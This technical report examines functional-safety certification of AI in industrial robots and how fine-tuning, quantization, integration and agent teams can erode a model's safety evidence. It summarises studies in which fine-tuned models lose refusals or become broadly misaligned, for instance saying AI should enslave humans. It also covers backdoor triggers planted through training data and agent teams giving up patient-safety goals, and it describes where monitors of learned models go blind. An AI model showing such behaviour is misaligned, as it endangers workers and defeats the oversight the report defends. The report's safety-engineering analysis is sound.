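| A fine-tuned vision model that detects people and triggers the protective stop | A1 | II or III | Depends on the available evidence |
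| A general language model that plans which box to fetch next | C or D | III | No known requirements at C, existing standards at D |

The first use shows that class I can include software that uses AI. Even learned parameters can qualify if engineers analyse them afterwards and can verify what they do. A component can also contain elements of different classes. For example, the vision model's C++ libraries could be class I even if its weights were class III.

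The language model may belong at level C, even though its plans do not operate the brakes. TR 5469's example of level C is AI that changes how often a safety function has to act. A planner that repeatedly sends the robot across a walkway does this, and Sonair lists only four demands an hour in its sensor's safety data. To argue for level D, the integrator would have to show that no plan could undermine the protective stop.

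### The third edition and ISO/IEC TS 22440

The third edition of IEC 61508 uses the same three classes to define its scope. The draft of part 1 on BSI's website covers class I software, and covers class II software when combined with the additional requirements of ISO/IEC TS 22440. It does not cover class III software, for which a SIL applies only to the hardware. An integrator could therefore run a language model on a computer suitable for SIL 2 functions, but could not claim SIL 2 for the model's decisions. The draft of part 3, also from BSI, is less clear because it mentions classes II and III together without specifying what applies to them.

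The third edition has not yet been published. According to Genorma, part 1 limits its requirements on AI, human factors and security to the hazard and risk analysis, and refers to outside guidance for the rest. Most of the detail on class II will therefore have to come from TS 22440.

TS 22440, a three-part technical specification covering requirements, guidance and examples, doesn't appear to have been published either. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* lists the first part as a project that began in February 2025. The third part was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*. A joint group of AI and functional safety specialists is writing the series, according to ISO/IEC's proposal for the second part, *Artificial intelligence*.

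Until TS 22440 appears, the developer of a class II model has no agreed list of requirements to meet. TR 5469 describes possible methods but requires none. IET's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from a British engineering institution, accepts that AI cannot be shown to comply with conventional good practice and advises developers to compensate with other safety arguments. In *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, a commentary on TR 5469, Ladkin (2024) calls it an open question how engineers can verify and validate learned subsystems in safety-critical applications.

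### A battery estimator under ISO/PAS 8800

Carmakers already have a specification of this kind, ISO/PAS 8800, which adds rules for AI and is meant for use alongside two other standards. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions of electronic systems in road vehicles, and ISO 21448 covers hazards from systems that work as designed but don't perform well enough, for instance because of a camera's limits.

According to *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025), ISO 26262 still applies to the vehicle function as a whole, to its conventional parts, and to software that prepares data for the AI model or processes its output. ISO/PAS 8800 applies to the AI model and the AI system around it. The vehicle's designers assign safety requirements to the AI system. If it cannot meet them, they may have to change the design, such as by restricting the conditions in which the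 function operates or adding a second sensor.

Skoglund and colleagues applied this approach to a neural network that estimates how much charge remains in an electric car's battery. A wrong estimate can lead to overcharging and, in extreme cases, to a runaway rise in temperature. In their design, a simpler conventional monitor blocks dangerous outputs. They went through the sensor faults listed in ISO 26262 and assigned the countermeasures either to the monitor, where familiar methods are enough, or to the network, where ISO/PAS 8800 applies.

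They then tested how the network responds to corrupted inputs. The network was itself a reused component, since another research team had published it already trained. Each estimate uses 300 successive readings of voltage, current and temperature, scaled to between 0 and 1 and stored as 64-bit numbers. In each experiment, they fixed one bit of one input at 0 or 1 for an entire battery discharge and compared the estimates with the original ones. They tested bits 3 to 64 of all three inputs at both values, for a total of 372 cases.

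Faults in the voltage input caused the largest errors, followed by current and then temperature, even though fixing bits at 0 distorted the temperature data most. The network evidently weights the inputs differently, so engineers could not have predicted the effect of a fault from the size of the distortion.

The effect also depended on the battery's charge. Fixing bit 11 of the voltage at 1 made a significant difference only below about 44%. Bits 2 to 12 hold the exponent, which sets a number's approximate size. For scaled values between 0.5 and 1, bit 11 is already 1, so the fault changes nothing. When the scaled voltage falls to 0.4, the fault turns it into 1.6.

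A conventional check could catch that reading, because 1.6 is outside the permitted range. The same check would miss other faults. With bit 10 fixed at 0, a value of 0.7 becomes about 0.04, which is wrong but within the range. To detect that error, the system would have to compare the reading with readings from other sensors or with earlier values.

The experiment shows that fault injection, an established method in functional safety, also yields useful information about a neural network. It provides much less evidence about failures that come from learning. Skoglund and colleagues name the quality and continuing validity of the training data as the main additional concerns for AI, but they did not test what happens when a battery ages or differs from the one used in training. They left the evaluation of the monitor to future work.

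### Can a foundation model be class II?

The two worked examples in TR 5469 suggest that an opaque model is not automatically class III. One is a deep network that processes a car's camera images. In the other, a mobile warehouse robot uses a network to estimate the distance to whatever each pixel shows, and conventional software stops the robot if anything is too close. The report places both at level A1 and in class II, although nobody can interpret the networks' weights.

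A company could follow the warehouse example with a foundation model by fine-tuning it to estimate distances from one type of camera, freezing the weights and using no other output. The company can measure the correct distance, so it can write a specification and count errors. The original training may help, because its data probably includes far more kinds of clothing, posture and lighting than the company could photograph.

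But the examples list questions and types of evidence, such as test plans and criteria for when to stop testing, without specifying what results would be good enough. Neither shows that a network achieved a particular SIL. Almost any developer can write a test plan, so class II would mean little if writing one were enough.

The more serious objection is that a company that fine-tunes GR00T N1.7 can document its own recordings in the way TR 5469 describes, but not the data that NVIDIA and Alibaba used in the original training. TR 5469 covers three stages: acquiring data, learning from them and producing outputs. For the car's network, the second stage includes specifying how much data the developer needs, which objects and weather conditions the data cover, and how people label the images. In its example, two people label each image independently and a third person checks a random tenth of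 the images.

Testing can compensate for some of this missing information. New images from the packing hall cannot have been in the original training data, so they provide an independent test. They are less useful for detecting deliberate manipulation, because, as TR 5469 warns, an attacker can tamper with training data so that a network behaves correctly in normal tests and fails only when a particular trigger appears. Removing rarely active parts of the network and retraining it on protected data reduces this risk but doesn't prove that no trigger remains. Widely reused models are also easier to attack, because anyone can download a public model to practise on, and inputs designed to cause errors in one network often cause errors in others.

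Whether a fine-tuned detector belongs in class II therefore depends on whether assessors accept evidence about the finished detector alone or also require evidence about how the base model was trained. TR 5469 leaves the choice of properties to each case, so two assessors could reasonably disagree. Class II seems defensible for a frozen detector with a single measurable output if the base model's developer documents the training data and protects it from tampering. Otherwise, the company would have to rely almost entirely on its own tests, and an assessor would have good reason to treat the detector as class III.

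A general language model that plans the robot's work has a much weaker case. To verify a network under TR 5469, a developer should define the correct output for a given input and the range of inputs the network will evaluate. An instruction such as "clear this area" can have many acceptable plans, and whether one is safe may depend on information missing from the instruction and the camera image. If the planner also stores notes from earlier shifts and acts on them, its behaviour changes during operation even though its weights do not, which arguably conflicts with the rule against learning in use. Such a planner would remain in class III, and the integrator could use it only at level D.

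## Why a model's safety evidence may not survive adaptation and integration

Suppose an assessor accepts a developer's evidence for a model that detects people. The integrator then fine-tunes the model on images of its packing hall, compresses it to fit a robot's computer and connects it to other software. Each step produces something the developer never tested, so the integrator has to work out how much of the evidence still applies. IEC 61508 has a procedure for this, but it was written for conventional software.

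### How IEC 61508 handles a change

An engineer who wants to change released software first submits a formal request that states the reason for the change, its scope and the hazards it may affect. The engineers then carry out an impact analysis. Under the CASS template, this identifies which part of the software will change, which documents need updating and which development phase the engineers must return to. After someone with authority approves the change, the engineers reverify the changed and affected modules, repeat earlier tests to check that nothing has stopped working, and revalidate the complete system.

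Suppose the supplier of a safety controller changes the module that filters out false echoes. The controller has 40 modules, and only two others use the filter's output. The engineers reverify the filter and those two modules, and keep the existing reviews and test results for the other 37. Tests of the complete system can cover only a sample of situations, so much of the evidence still comes from the older reviews and tests.

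Earlier safety evidence can be reused after a change only if engineers can tell which parts the change affects. CASS therefore asks for a modular design with low coupling, in which modules depend on each other as little as possible. Fine-tuning a neural network does not confine changes in this way, since even methods that train only a small add-on can alter the calculations for every input. The integrator therefore cannot rely on older results and must test the complete model again.

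Much of the research on such side effects concerns whether language models refuse harmful requests. A packing robot's protective stop does not depend on refusals, but they are still a useful indicator of how far the effects of a change can spread. Developers train and test refusals before release, and most people who adapt a model do not intend to change them.

### Fine-tuning on harmless data

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) describes an early experiment that used ordinary training data with no harmful content. The researchers trained two chat models, each for a single pass through common datasets of instructions and answers. Before and after this training, they tested the models on 330 harmful instructions, and GPT-4 rated the answers from 1 to 5. The table shows the share of answers that received the worst rating.

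| Model | Dataset | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct (questions about images) | 0% | 18.8% |

Adding examples of refusals to the training data only partly restored the model's safety. GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate after training on Alpaca was 31.8%. It fell to 19.7% with 500 such examples and to 22.1% with 1,000, which was still four times the rate before training on Alpaca.

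Both models are now old, but the problem persists. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports similar losses in three audio models. Researchers also disagree about the cause. According to *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026), some explanations concern the model, such as safety training that affects only a small part of the weights, while others concern the fine-tuning data and its similarity to the safety training data. Without an agreed cause, an integrator cannot argue that its kind of fine-tuning is harmless.

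### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning a model on flawed data for a narrow task can make it behave badly on unrelated ones, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained undisclosed security flaws. When asked questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers 20% of the time, for example that AI should enslave humans. The original model never did. With the newer GPT-4.1, the figure was about 50%.

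In one control experiment, the training examples contained the same insecure code, but the user had asked for it, for instance for teaching. The model did not develop similar behaviour. An integrator whose impact analysis recorded only the added code could not have told the two datasets apart.

Testing can also miss the effect. When Betley and colleagues asked for answers formatted as Python code, models gave misaligned answers more often, and some that had seemed unaffected gave them too. The effect was stronger when a question's format was closer to that of the training data.

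Inspecting the training data may not help either. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers made a GPT-4.1 model misaligned by training it on insecure code, then had it write sequences of numbers. They removed every sequence containing numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Training on the remaining sequences could still make another model misaligned. So when a company uses one model to generate training data for another, a reviewer could approve every example and still miss the problem.

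### Evidence that the damage is avoidable

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, found that emergent misalignment was less common than the first results suggested. They trained 12 open models on secure and insecure code, using two random seeds, which control the randomness in training. Only two models, each with more than 200 billion parameters, showed a significant effect with both seeds. Three others showed it with one seed.

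The effect also tended to appear late in training. In five of the seven runs where it occurred, stopping early would have avoided it while keeping at least 90% of the new skill. For GPT-4o, a much lower learning rate, which makes each training step smaller, removed about three quarters of the misalignment with little loss of task performance. Betley and colleagues had doubted that early stopping would help, but their evidence came from a single model with 32 billion parameters. Schreiber and Goldstein's wider comparison is more convincing, at least for code. When they trained 12 models on reckless medical advice, as many as they had trained on code, all 12 became misaligned, and early stopping could not prevent this without losing more than 10% of the skill.

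For an assessor, the difference between seeds may matter more than the averages. Llama-3.1-70B became significantly misaligned with one seed but not with the other, although the data and settings were the same. A complete description of the fine-tuning process would therefore not have shown whether the resulting model was misaligned, so someone had to test the weights. Early stopping also requires testing the weights at each stage, and the developer must know which behaviour to measure.

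Repairs can also seem more effective than they are. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to reverse the misalignment almost at once, but differences in answer length largely explained this. After the researchers corrected for length, further training could repeatedly make the models misaligned and then aligned again. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a study of three mitigations that lowered the rate of misbehaviour, but particular contexts, some of them harmless, still triggered it. An integrator that repeated only its standard tests might never encounter those contexts.

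Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) come closest to an impact analysis in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*. They recorded a model's activations (the internal values it computes as it reads a question) before fine-tuning, and could predict from them how well aligned its answers would be afterwards. Such predictions could help a developer choose which tests to repeat first, but they don't put a limit on what might change. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for eight kinds of misbehaviour, describes why fine-tuning has such broad effects as an open question.

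### Lower numerical precision

Compression doesn't involve retraining the model, so an integrator may see it as packaging. The usual method, quantization, stores the weights with fewer bits. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested whether a company could check only the quality of a compressed model's answers and assume its safety behaviour had survived. The experiment covered 51 combinations of model and format, using six models of up to about 7 billion parameters.

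In nine combinations, answer quality held steady or improved while the refusal rate for harmful requests fell by at least 10 percentage points. The worst was a 4-bit version of Llama 3.2 1B, which scored 8 points higher on the quality measure while its refusal rate fell by 68 points. Seven of the nine used one of two 4-bit methods, AWQ and GPTQ. Refusal rates changed by less than 3 points in the 5-bit, 6-bit and 8-bit versions in another format, GGUF. Mild compression preserved refusals quite well, at least in small models.

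Averages can hide large changes in individual models. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) measured how often models refused 250 harmless requests. Across all models, the refusal rate barely changed, from 18.6% at the original 16 bits to 19.1% at 4 bits. But it rose by 22.4 percentage points in one Qwen model and fell by 15.2 in a larger model from the same family. At 8 bits, no model's refusal rate changed significantly.

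The same can happen within one model. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) compressed the cache, in which a model keeps intermediate results about the text so far, and left the weights alone. With a 4-bit cache, Mistral-7B's refusal rate on 320 harmful requests fell only from 35.6% to 33.4%, or from 114 refusals to 107. Yet 20.2% of the original refusals, about 23, had turned into compliance. The model must therefore have started refusing about 16 requests that it had previously accepted:

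114 − 23 + 16 = 107

Compressing a people detector could make it more dangerous without changing its overall detection rate. For example, the compressed version might miss ten crouching workers whom the original found, but find ten standing workers whom the original missed. The integrator should therefore run both versions on the same images and compare their detections one by one. This needs no new recordings and resembles the regression tests that engineers already use for conventional software.

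### Robot policies and new kinds of output

A model may also behave differently when the integrator uses it for a new task. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that, on one set of harmful requests, the same model refused 45.7% when answering questions about images but only 4.9% when locating objects in them. A robot that needs coordinates to pick something up would use the model to locate objects, so a developer's question-answering tests would lead the robot's integrator to greatly overestimate how often the model refuses harmful requests.

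Fine-tuning on examples of safe behaviour reduced this weakness. The fine-tuned model refused 68.9% of the requests to locate objects, although none of the training examples came from that set. Its scores for locating objects stayed within 3.5 points of the original model's on every subtest. Adaptation can therefore improve a safety property as well as damage one, but improving it depends on somebody noticing the problem.

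Robot policies require further adaptation because they output movement. Developers typically start with a vision-language model and then train it to imitate recorded robot demonstrations (*Vision-Language-Action Safety*, 2026). *HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) examined how this second stage affects safety, using pairs of simulated tasks that require almost the same movement, such as placing a power bank on a tray or on a stove. Four policies learned only from demonstrations of the safe versions.

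As the policies became better at the safe tasks, they also completed more of the hazardous ones. In one pouring task, the π0 policy's success rate rose from 0 to 24% on the safe version and from 0 to 18% on the version with electronics as the target. The same problem occurred on a real robot arm.

The early versions completed few hazardous tasks because they could hardly complete any tasks, so these results don't show that training removed an earlier ability to recognise danger. Tests of a base model can mislead in the same way. Without fine-tuning, GR00T N1.7 would complete almost no hazardous tasks on Unitree's humanoid, because it reportedly completes almost none of any kind. Chen and colleagues partly avoid this problem by also recording how close the robot came to completing a hazardous task.

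The two remedies tested both had weaknesses. The first used a separate vision-language model to check the robot's actions, but that model had blind spots of its own. The second added demonstrations in which the robot refused a hazardous task. When the safe and hazardous versions of a task looked or sounded alike, the policy tended to learn superficial cues instead of the hazard itself.

### Faults that arise between components

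An integrator can also change a model's effect without changing the model, by connecting it to other components. Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, call the combined effect of connected components a cascade. In their hypothetical example, an employee tells a company's mental health chatbot, "I'm feeling overwhelmed". A database adds recent messages about deadlines and late nights, an outside service classifies the case as a crisis, and a language model writes a response suited to a crisis. The employer ends up with a formal report about what was only a passing moment of stress.

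Testing the components separately could miss this, because each may work as its supplier intended. Testing the complete chatbot might reveal the unnecessary report but not its cause. Neumann and Singh argue that such faults are hard to trace because components influence each other in ways that nobody can neatly separate, each company sees only its own part, and the software may choose different components for each request.

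Their paper is an argument with no experiment, so it does not show how common such faults are, but it does explain why the modular approach to changes fails for the whole system. If the outside service changes its threshold for a crisis, the language model's weights and test results stay the same, but the model now receives cases nobody tested it on. Similarly, a new planner could send the packing robot into a part of the hall where its people detector has never operated.

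### Teams of agents

Two recent studies measured what happens when the connected components are AI agents, models that use tools and carry out tasks on their own. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers built from the same model. In one task, the agents wrote a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was meant to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient.

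The two goals conflict. Treatment costs $4,000 and discharge $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Catching 95% of them means treating at least 27, so even a program that treated nobody else would cost:

(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) ÷ 100 = $1,445 per patient

The agents therefore had to decide how much safety to give up, and teams usually gave up more than single agents did. The table shows, in percentage points, how much smaller a share of sepsis cases the teams' programs caught than programs written by a single agent using the same model.

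| Anthropic model | Shortfall of the team |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | About 5 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | About 1 point |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36 points |
| Mythos Preview | 59 points |

These results also show that a new version of a model needs fresh tests in its actual role, in addition to losing the operating history of the old one. A company that had tested this team with Opus 4.1 might have decided that a shortfall of 5 points was acceptable. With Opus 4.6 the shortfall would have been 35 points, and tests of a single agent would not have revealed the difference. The shortfalls also followed no consistent trend. When the agents built a news recommender that had to limit misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest shortfall, at 3 points, while the other four models fell short by 12 to 17.

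In the sepsis task, single agents caught on average 24 points more cases than teams. The main cause seems to have been that nobody in the team took responsibility for the whole program. Teams tested the finished program less often, noticed harm less often and were less likely to fix it. When Srinivasan and colleagues controlled for these three behaviours, the difference shrank to 4 points. This explanation fitted the news recommender less well.

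Having the agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. The most dependable remedy was to have the manager write a safety specification for the whole system and to give one programmer the authority to fix any part of it. Functional safety engineers would recognise both measures. However, the study covers only Anthropic's models, and even this remedy left Opus 4.6 short by 8 points on the news recommender.

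*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared teams of agents that each work for a different person but share a resource with a single coordinating agent, across 77 scenarios. In one environment, researchers' agents shared a limited computing budget. Teams using Claude Opus 5 achieved 30% of the best possible result, compared with 64% for the coordinator. In another, agents booked urgent patients into a full clinic. When a patient's information arrived over several calls, teams using GPT-5.6-sol succeeded in 56.9% of cases and the coordinator in 92.6%.

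Changing the agents' tools or instructions had large effects, even though the weights stayed the same. Opus 5 teams in the clinic did better without a messaging tool (81.0%) than with one (69.5%). Stricter booking instructions, which also told agents to act on information from other callers, raised the success rate of teams with messaging from 70.5% to 95.3%, well above the coordinator's 84.3%. A test result for Opus 5 in this clinic is therefore of little use unless the developer states the exact tools and instructions.

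A remedy from one setting may not work in another. Putting one agent in charge helped with the shared computing budget, but giving one agent sole control of the checkout made almost no difference when agents placed a group order or booking. Agents often completed the order before reading messages from the others, so Paliskara and colleagues had the software block the checkout until the agent had read them. When they reran failed Opus 5 attempts with this block, 73% succeeded, compared with 46% without it. The block works like an interlock on a machine guard, which prevents a dangerous step until a condition is met, without relying on anyone's judgement.

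### Which evidence survives which change

How much of a developer's evidence an integrator can keep depends on the kind of evidence and the kind of change. The table gives a cautious reading of these experiments for an integrator supporting a safety claim.

| Developer's evidence | New prompt, tools or agent team | Lower precision | Fine-tuning | New model version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records of training data and methods | Keep | Keep | Keep, and add the new data | Replace |
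| Tests of the code that runs the model | Keep if the code is the same | Repeat for the new number format | Keep if the code and model structure are the same | Keep if the code and model structure are the same |
| Error rate for one measured output, such as "person" or "no person" | Keep only if inputs and output are the same | Compare case by case, and repeat in full at 4 bits or below | Repeat | Repeat |
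| Tests of refusals and general behaviour | Repeat in the new role | Compare case by case, and repeat in full at 4 bits or below | Repeat | Repeat |
| Tests of the complete system | Repeat | Repeat | Repeat | Repeat |

The 4-bit threshold comes from language models, most of them small, and a people detector might need a different one. The entries for error rates are partly inferred, because most of the experiments measured refusals or harmful answers. A detector with one narrow output may well be more stable, but its developer would have to show that.

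Training records and tests of ordinary code stay valid longest, but they are the least useful evidence for predicting what the model will do. The model's test results are more useful for this but quickly go out of date. The tests themselves remain usable for longer, and an integrator that has the developer's test images, correct answers and pass criteria can rerun them after every change. If the developer publishes only a score, that score may be for a model the integrator no longer uses.

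## Keeping the model outside the certified safety function

Most integrators of industrial robots avoid having to show that a learned model is dependable. They let the model run the machine and rely on a simpler certified function to limit or stop the machine when the model makes a dangerous mistake. The Bureau of Indian Standards edition of TR 5469 supports this approach and describes an architecture that stays safe when the AI fails as preferable to relying on better AI alone.

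### The path from sensor to drive

Two separate chains of signals control the packing robot's motors. In the first, the model interprets camera images and sends movement commands to the drive through an ordinary controller. The second is the protective stop. When the certified scanner detects someone, the safety controller switches off a dedicated safety input on the drive. The drive then stops the current that turns the motors, and the brakes close. Even if the model keeps sending commands, the drive can't act on them.

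The safety controller can also enforce limits. Certified sensors in the joints measure the arm's position and speed, and the controller stops the arm if it moves too fast or leaves a permitted space. This check doesn't depend on how the model produced the movement.

The integrator has to show that the model cannot interfere with the safety chain. If both run on one computer, the model might take processor time or memory that the safety program needs. A separate safety controller with its own power supply prevents this, but the model could still interfere in ways that are easier to overlook and that the scanner's certificate does not cover. An AI agent with access to the engineering software might be able to change the size of the protective zone. The robot could also hold a large box in front of the scanner, or pick up a load too heavy for the brakes to stop in the calculated time.

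### Switching to a fallback

Cutting the power is the simplest response to a dangerous command, but it stops production and can make a humanoid fall. TR 5469 therefore also describes a fallback controller, a conventional program that takes over when a monitor detects a problem. The fallback usually does the job worse than the model. It might, for example, move the arm slowly back to a rest position.

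The monitor can check the model's inputs or its outputs. Checking the inputs means looking for images unlike those in the training data. TR 5469 warns that simple limits on the inputs are unlikely to reveal gaps in the training data when each input contains many values. The model's confidence is also unreliable, because networks can assign high confidence to wrong answers. Checking the output is easier if engineers can state which movements are dangerous.

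The monitor also has to act while the fallback can still prevent harm. If an arm can slow by 2.5 metres per second every second, and the monitor and fallback take 0.1 seconds to react, the monitor has to trigger early enough to allow for both the reaction time and the braking time.

| Speed towards the boundary | Travel during reaction | Travel while braking | Latest point to act |
|---|---|---|---|
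| 1 m/s | 0.1 m | 0.2 m | 0.3 m before the boundary |
| 2 m/s | 0.2 m | 0.8 m | 1.0 m before the boundary |

A fixed limit one metre from the boundary would be safe at both speeds, but it would keep a slow arm out of 0.7 metres of usable space. TR 5469 warns that if the limits are too simple, the AI behaves much like the limiter, which removes the benefit of using AI. One solution is a control barrier function, a formula that uses the machine's current position and speed to calculate whether it can still stay within the safe region. The monitor allows any command that keeps this possible and switches to the fallback before it becomes impossible. The formula needs a correct description of how the machine moves, so a heavier load could invalidate it.

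### Fraunhofer IKS's safety envelope for Hitachi

The German research institute Fraunhofer IKS built such an architecture for Hitachi between August 2024 and March 2025. The institute's *Sicherheitsarchitektur für KI-Komponenten in der Produktion* (2026) describes a simulated robot arm that had to move a workpiece to a target without hitting a worker, who entered the shared space in different ways. The arm's motion planner had learned by trial and error, so there was no guarantee about which movements it would choose.

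The researchers started with a general list of AI risk factors and identified those that affected this system. For each remaining risk, they chose a measure that works while the robot is running. Together, these measures form a safety envelope that protects, monitors and checks the planner. The design implements the architecture in TR 5469.

They then ran 10,000 simulated scenarios and recorded how many ended safely and how many ended with the task complete. Each measure improved safety on its own, and combining them all improved it further, which suggests that they dealt with different risks. But the envelope sometimes intervened when the planner would have finished safely anyway, so the robot completed fewer tasks.

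Fraunhofer IKS considers this loss of productivity acceptable. Its summary doesn't give the size of either effect, so another manufacturer couldn't use the result to estimate how many stops to expect. The experiment used a simulated worker in a simple task. The experiment supports the choice of architecture but doesn't establish a SIL for the envelope.

### NVIDIA's Halos for Robotics

In June 2026, NVIDIA (2026) announced Halos for Robotics, a set of hardware and software for building robot safety systems. Its computer, IGX Thor, can run large AI models, and the computer's chip contains a "safety island", a group of processors with their own power, clocks and connections. In one configuration, NVIDIA also divides the main processors so that AI programs run under Linux and safety-critical programs run under QNX, an operating system with a long record in certified products.

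This hardware could support the arrangement described above, with the model on the main processors and a simple program on the safety island that stops the robot. NVIDIA's main example of a safety application instead uses a model's output to determine when to switch off a safety system. An autonomous forklift loading a trailer often slows to a crawl or stops because its onboard sensors wrongly identify the trailer's walls and cargo as obstacles. NVIDIA's solution uses cameras around the loading area and an AI model that detects workers. If the forklift is inside the trailer and the model detects nobody in the area, a program on the safety island temporarily switches off the forklift's onboard safety system, then switches it back on when the model detects a worker entering.

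Although simple logic on isolated hardware makes the final decision, that decision depends on the AI. If the model misses a worker, the safety island will correctly follow its rules and leave the forklift's protection off. Suppose workers enter the area ten times a day while the forklift is in the trailer, and the model misses one entry in 10,000:

10 ÷ 24 × 0.0001 ≈ 4.2 × 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour

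That does not meet even SIL 1. To reach SIL 2, the model would have to miss fewer than one entry in about 417,000, before counting any hardware failures. The SIL of the safety island does not change this number.

NVIDIA includes a monitor that restores the forklift's onboard protection if the lights dim, steam blocks a camera or the connection fails. The monitor covers conditions in which the model is likely to be unreliable, but the model could also miss a crouching worker in a clear image. Another component combines the reports from several cameras and passes on only those that meet a high confidence threshold. This reduces false alarms, but it could also suppress a correct report that someone has entered. An integrator could use the same cameras with much less risk by allowing them only to slow or stop the forklift, never to switch off its onboard protection.

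NVIDIA's announcements mix finished assessments with planned ones. The table shows the status in June 2026, according to NVIDIA's press release, technical blog and product brief. ASIL is the automotive counterpart of SIL in ISO 26262, graded from A to D.

| Part | Status |
|---|---|
| Development process for the chip and basic software | "Compliant" with ISO 26262 up to ASIL D and "compatible" with IEC 61508 up to SIL 3 |
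| Chip's protection against random failure | Meets ASIL B requirements and is "compatible" up to SIL 2, or SIL 3 for the safety island |
| IGX Thor, Halos OS and the sensor connection | TÜV Rheinland was inspecting their readiness for certification |
| Forklift example | TÜV Rheinland had inspected the safety concept |
| Agility's humanoid Digit | Still needed third-party certification |
| Software for the external cameras | Available for early access |

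NVIDIA uses the term "compatible", but IEC 61508 defines no such status. One answer in NVIDIA's *Robotics Safety* describes the IGX hardware as certified, but another refers readers to third-party documents for the exact configuration and scope. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for version 1.2.1 of the camera software advise against using some of its features in production.

NVIDIA also runs an inspection laboratory, accredited by the American body ANAB, where its experts check whether a customer has integrated Halos correctly. The customer then takes the laboratory's certificate to an independent certifier, which could save the customer from reassessing the whole platform. But NVIDIA is inspecting systems built on its own products, so the independent certifier's work remains important.

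The computer comes with a safety manual and an analysis of its hardware failures, as a certified component should, but GR00T, the model that might run on it, has neither.

### FAME, a monitor for a pedestrian detector

In *Taming Silent Failures*, Yang and Wang (2025) measured how well a monitor can catch a learned model's mistakes. Their framework, FAME, turns a written safety rule into a small program that checks the model's outputs while the model runs. They tested it in a driving simulator on YOLOv4, a widely used object-detection network.

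The rule applied to any object that the network classified as a pedestrian within 30 metres of the car. While the object stayed within that distance, the network had to report it with a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of the camera's frames. The monitor took less than 0.1% of the processor time that the network needed.

In 100 ordinary scenarios, the monitor raised no false alarms. Another 100 scenarios contained rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians. The network failed in 31 of these without giving any sign of a problem, and the monitor detected 29 of the failures, or 93.5%. In one case, glare hid a pedestrian for 12 frames, and the monitor detected that someone the network had been tracking had disappeared without leaving the area.

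The monitor missed two failures, and in both the network classified a pedestrian with high confidence as something else, such as a statue. The monitor's rule didn't apply because it covered only objects classified as pedestrians. Yang and Wang propose adding a rule that a real pedestrian must never be classified as a statue. This can be checked in a simulator, where the software has a record of which objects are pedestrians. On the road, the monitor would need another way to identify pedestrians, which is the task the network was supposed to perform.

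The detection rate is also less impressive than it looks because Yang and Wang identified failures using the same safety rule that the monitor checks. The experiment therefore mostly shows that the monitor detects violations of its own rule.

The sample is also small. With 29 detections out of 31, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from about 79% to 99%. The observed miss rate for dangerous errors, 6.5%, is within the PFD range for SIL 1, but the interval's upper limit of 21% is not. Yang and Wang calculate a similar interval for false alarms, which could occur in up to 3.6% of ordinary scenarios. At that rate, a robot that handles 1,000 boxes a day would make 36 unnecessary stops a day, if each box counts as one scenario.

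### How often the model needs the guard

Suppose an integrator has found a guard that works independently of the model. The model plans the arm's path and normally keeps it out of a walkway. If the arm heads there anyway, the guard stops it. The guard has 2.3 dangerous failures per ten million hours, all of them hidden, and technicians test it once a year:

PFD = 0.00000023 × 8,760 ÷ 2 ≈ 0.001

If the model calls on the guard once in ten years, and someone is hurt whenever the guard fails to respond, the expected frequency of harm is:

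0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0001 per year, or once in 10,000 years

Now an update makes the model head for the walkway every week. Multiplying 52 calls by 0.001 would give one injury in 19 years, but this would count the same broken guard many times. In practice the first call after the guard breaks would cause the injury, and the company would then repair the guard. The frequency of harm therefore can't exceed the frequency with which the guard breaks:

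0.00000023 × 8,760 ≈ 0.002 per year, or once in about 500 years

For frequencies in between, the share of guard failures that lead to harm equals the chance that a call arrives before the next test. If calls arrive at random and the model makes an average of n calls between tests, this share is 1 − (1 − e^(−n)) ÷ n.

| Calls on the guard | Guard failures that lead to harm | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|
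| Once in 10 years | 5% | Once in about 10,000 years |
| Once a year | 37% | Once in about 1,350 years |
| Once a month | 92% | Once in about 540 years |
| Once a week | 98% | Once in about 500 years |

The update makes harm about 20 times more frequent, although nobody has changed the guard. A fleet of 1,000 robots would have about two injuries a year instead of one every ten years. This increase would not show in the guard's certificate, because the guard's PFD of just over 0.001 is within SIL 2 for low demand, and its PFH of 2.3 × 10⁻⁷ is within SIL 2 for high demand.

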